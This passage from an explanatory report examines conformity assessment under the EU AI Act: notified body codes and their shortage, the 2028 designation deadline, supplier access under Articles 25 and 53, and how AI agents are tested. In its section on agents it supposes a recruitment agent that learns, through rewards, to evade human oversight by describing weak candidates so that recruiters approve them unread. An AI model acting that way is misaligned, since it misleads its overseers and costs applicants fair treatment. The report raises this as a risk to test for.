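| AIH | 8 | The underlying technology, such as rule-based systems, machine learning on text or images, generative AI and agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes describe what a system is for, and the AIH codes describe how it works. To assess software that uses a generative model to recognise emotions, a body would probably need both AIB 0203 and AIH 0301.

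No code in Annex XIV covers combinations of components or human oversight. An assessment body can hold several technology codes, such as AIH 0203 for machine learning on text, which would suit many content filters, and AIH 0301 for generative AI, which includes systems built on general-purpose models. Holding both would show that the body understands each kind of technology, but not that it can measure how one changes the effect of the other. Annex XIV also has no rule on whether a system that contains both needs a body with both codes.

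Job screening has no code for its purpose, because the Act requires no notified body for it. If the Commission extended Annex VII to employment, it would presumably have to add one. The Commission can change the list of codes in response to technical progress or new scientific evidence, so it could also create a code for systems with several interacting safeguards. Applicants would then have to prove they have the relevant skill, although they would not have to use it in every assessment.

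### How many notified bodies there are

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. According to Standard Intelligence's *Notified bodies*, a commercial compliance guide, they had designated only a small number as of early 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a May 2026 statement by Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, that designation could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027.

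Neither statement includes a figure. Team-NB is probably the better guide because its members expect to go through the process, but it mainly represents the medical sector. The authoritative source is the list of bodies and their permitted activities that the European Commission must publish and keep up to date under *Article 35*. The list can change at any time, so a count is of little use without its date.

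National governments caused part of the delay. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that vet assessors and supervise the market, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

### The deadline of 28 January 2028

Under the amended Article 43(3), bodies already notified under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, may assess the AI in those products against Articles 8 to 15 without waiting for designation under the AI Act. An authority must first have checked, as part of their existing notification, that they meet certain rules in Article 31, including those on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

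The rules are less clear about what happens after that date. A recital describes the arrangement as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would end about six months before the AI requirements apply to regulated products on 2 August 2028, and a body still waiting for a decision might have to stop assessing AI. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. Recitals are not binding, so a body that applied on time has a reasonable case for continuing.

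Team-NB doubts that there is enough time. If designation starts in early 2027, less than two years will remain to designate the bodies and assess AI medical devices. It complains that legislators let almost two years pass largely unused, and that the lack of harmonised standards will make each assessment more complex. It expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and differences between countries, leading to a failed implementation for medical devices. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already raised the shortage of assessors with the Commission.

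Notified bodies would benefit from an easy designation process, so their warning is not neutral. But Taylor points out that they went through a similar process under the EU's medical technology regulations, so they are better placed than most to judge how long it takes.

The legislators' main answer is to let a body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law apply once and go through one assessment. A body that already holds a product designation can do the same. It deals with the authority it already knows, unless its government chooses another, and can reuse its existing certificates. A body that works under several product laws needs only one AI designation for all of them.

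However, authorities are required to offer the single application only where the product law provides for such a procedure. It also reduces paperwork but does not increase the number of trained assessors. The legislators eased demand for assessors somewhat by delaying the requirements and confirming that some manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body. Demand will be higher until those standards exist.

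A shortage would affect tests of combinations more than most other work, because a notified body decides for itself whether to ask for further tests, and one with a long queue of clients would be tempted to accept separate reports on each measure. The body may also lack suitable test data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that assessors may need independent, well-documented data for their own tests as well as access to the manufacturer's data. Without independent data, they could repeat a joint test only on cases that the provider had selected.

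### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The AI Office is solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first category include regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for the police, border authorities, courts and banks.

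For systems under the AI Office, third-party assessment before sale will mostly concern biometric systems, because the other Annex III uses do not involve a notified body and the largest group of these systems excludes regulated products. If the developer of a language model sold its own job-screening software, the AI Office would supervise the software on the market, but the developer would still assess it alone before sale.

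The notified bodies that carry out these assessments for the Commission charge the provider directly, and the Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. The Commission therefore has some control over quality and could tell the bodies to examine combined measures, but it relies on the same limited supply of assessors. Member states and the Commission are still discussing pre-market conformity assessment, which was on the September 2026 agenda of the European AI Board, where they coordinate, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

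Access should be easiest when one company makes both the model and the product. That company probably has a version of the model from before its safety training, so comparing the versions from before and after that training wouldn't require negotiating with a supplier. After sale, the AI Office can order the company to give it access to the system and explain how it works, and can appoint outside experts to help.

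Staffing may be the limit here too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained the power, on 2 August 2026, to demand access to the most advanced models. The amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

### What a company can obtain from its model supplier

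Most job-screening companies will build on a model from an unrelated developer, and Article 25 governs what they can obtain from that developer. Its rules differ depending on whether a company converts someone else's finished AI system or builds its own system with a supplied model.

| | Converting another provider's AI system to a high-risk use: Article 25(2) | Building a system with a supplied model or component: Article 25(4) |
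|---|---|---|
| What the supplier owes | Necessary information, including documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation | The information, capabilities, technical access and assistance set out in a written agreement |
| How much | What the new provider needs to comply, with access limited to what it can reasonably expect | What the provider needs to comply fully, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art |
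| When the duty does not apply | The supplier has clearly stated that its system is not to become high-risk | The supplier offers tools or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence |

The company builds its own software on a licensed model, so Article 25(4) applies. The amendment added AI models to that paragraph by name, and the model's developer cannot opt out through its terms of use. If the company had instead bought a general office chatbot and turned it into a recruitment tool, Article 25(2) would have entitled it to a list of known failures and to access for testing, but the chatbot's maker could have avoided this with a sentence in its terms of use.

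The company still has to negotiate the content of the agreement. A small software firm has little bargaining power against a large model developer, which may offer everyone the same standard contract. The amendment helps by setting the same maximum fine for breaches of both paragraphs as for breaches of the high-risk requirements. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which could include access for joint tests. Article 25 does not apply to job screening until 2 December 2027, so companies negotiating before then have only their ordinary contractual rights.

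Whether the company can demand a version of the model without safety training depends on what Article 9 requires. If the article requires only that the finished system leave an acceptable risk, the company can test that system and does not need the other version. If the article requires providers to investigate how their measures interact, the company has a much better claim. The dispute over Article 9(4) therefore affects access to the model as well as testing.

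Even then, the developer could reply that supplying a version without safety training is not the state of the art, or that such a version could do serious harm if it leaked. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to run the company's test cases on that version and return only the answers.

### What the model's developer must document

Separate rules in Article 53 require developers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. One set, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, describes how the developer trained the model. For models that pose systemic risk, it also includes details of adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or if the Commission designates it.

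The other set is for companies that build on the model. It must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. Its minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the technical means of integrating the model, the format of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data, but not a description of the safety training. The authorities may therefore receive an account of how a developer taught its model to refuse requests, while the job-screening company receives only a general account of the model's limits unless its contract entitles it to more, even though it has to show that its own software is safe.

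A notified body would not automatically get more access than the provider. Its right to examine a model under Annex VII comes from the provider's application, and the provider cannot hand over a version it has never had. A provider that expects an outside assessment should make sure its agreement with the supplier also gives the assessor access.

Developers of openly released models do not have to prepare these documents unless the models pose systemic risk, but anyone can download and test the models. Some developers also publish a version from before the safety training. Comparing the two versions would still give only an imprecise measure of the safety training's effect, because the earlier version has usually not learned to follow instructions either, so its mistakes would have several causes.

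### What the company can test without the supplier

The company controls the filter and can recruit the reviewers, so it can run the most important test for the maternity-leave problem without help. In the earlier example, adding the filter to the safety training and the reviewer raised the number of discriminatory assessments from 30 to 48. Both results come from tests with the safety training on, and they are enough to show that the filter interferes with the reviewer.

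The filter misses 60% of the cases that reach it, and the company could not find out whether this is because the safety training has already removed the easy ones. The answer matters more after the assessment, when the developer changes the safety training or the company considers another model. If the new model left a different mix of errors, the old results for the filter might no longer apply.

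### When the supplier updates the model

Developers must update the documents they provide to companies that use their models, but neither Article 25 nor Article 53 sets a notice period for model changes. The job-screening company could learn of a change from a new document or by noticing that the summaries looked different. In either case, it remains responsible for the software and needs a new conformity assessment if the update amounts to a substantial modification.

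The written agreement under Article 25(4) is the obvious place to deal with this. The company could ask for notice of any change to the safety training, the right to stay on one version while it repeats the joint trial, and access to the old version for some time afterwards. With both versions available, it could give recruiters summaries of the same applications from each and see whether they correct fewer unfair scores with the new one. If the developer has already withdrawn the old version, the company can compare the new results only with those of its earlier test, which involved different recruiters and perhaps different applications.

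### AI agents

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out using outside tools, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, conducts a first interview by chat, books further interviews and drafts rejection emails. It is high-risk for the same reason as the job-screening software, but it depends on more suppliers, since it may need an applicant database, a calendar and an email service as well as a language model. Article 25(4) covers tools and services too, so the agent's provider may have to negotiate several agreements. Several suppliers may also change their products without telling the provider.

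Some safeguards for agents reduce this dependence. The paper recommends limiting an agent's permissions outside the generative model. For instance, ordinary code could prevent the recruitment agent from sending any rejection until a recruiter has approved it. The provider can test that limit and switch it off, and it stays in place when the model is updated. But an update can change which rejections the agent proposes and how convincingly it explains them, so the provider would have to test the recruiter's approvals again.

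Another problem is that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may teach an agent to evade human oversight. A recruitment agent rewarded for filling interview slots quickly might learn to describe weak candidates in terms that recruiters approve without reading further. This problem would come from the interaction between the model's training and the human check, so a provider that knows nothing about the training would have to discover it by watching recruiters at work.

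Agents can also change while in use, as they store memories and adjust to feedback. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent does not currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. This legal argument is based partly on draft standards, and no court or authority has confirmed it. It is persuasive for combined measures, because testing them together before sale covers only the agent as it was then.

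By early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, although the Commission must produce guidelines on Article 25 and on the high-risk requirements. Annex XIV places agentic AI under AIH 0401, a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. An agent built on a language model also fits the description of generative AI in AIH 0301, so it is unclear which code a notified body would need.

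The paper recommends that providers start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An assessor could use that inventory to choose which combinations to test. For example, if it shows that the recruitment agent writes the summary and sends the rejection, only the recruiter's approval can stop a misleading summary from losing a candidate the job, so the assessor should test the summary and the approval together.
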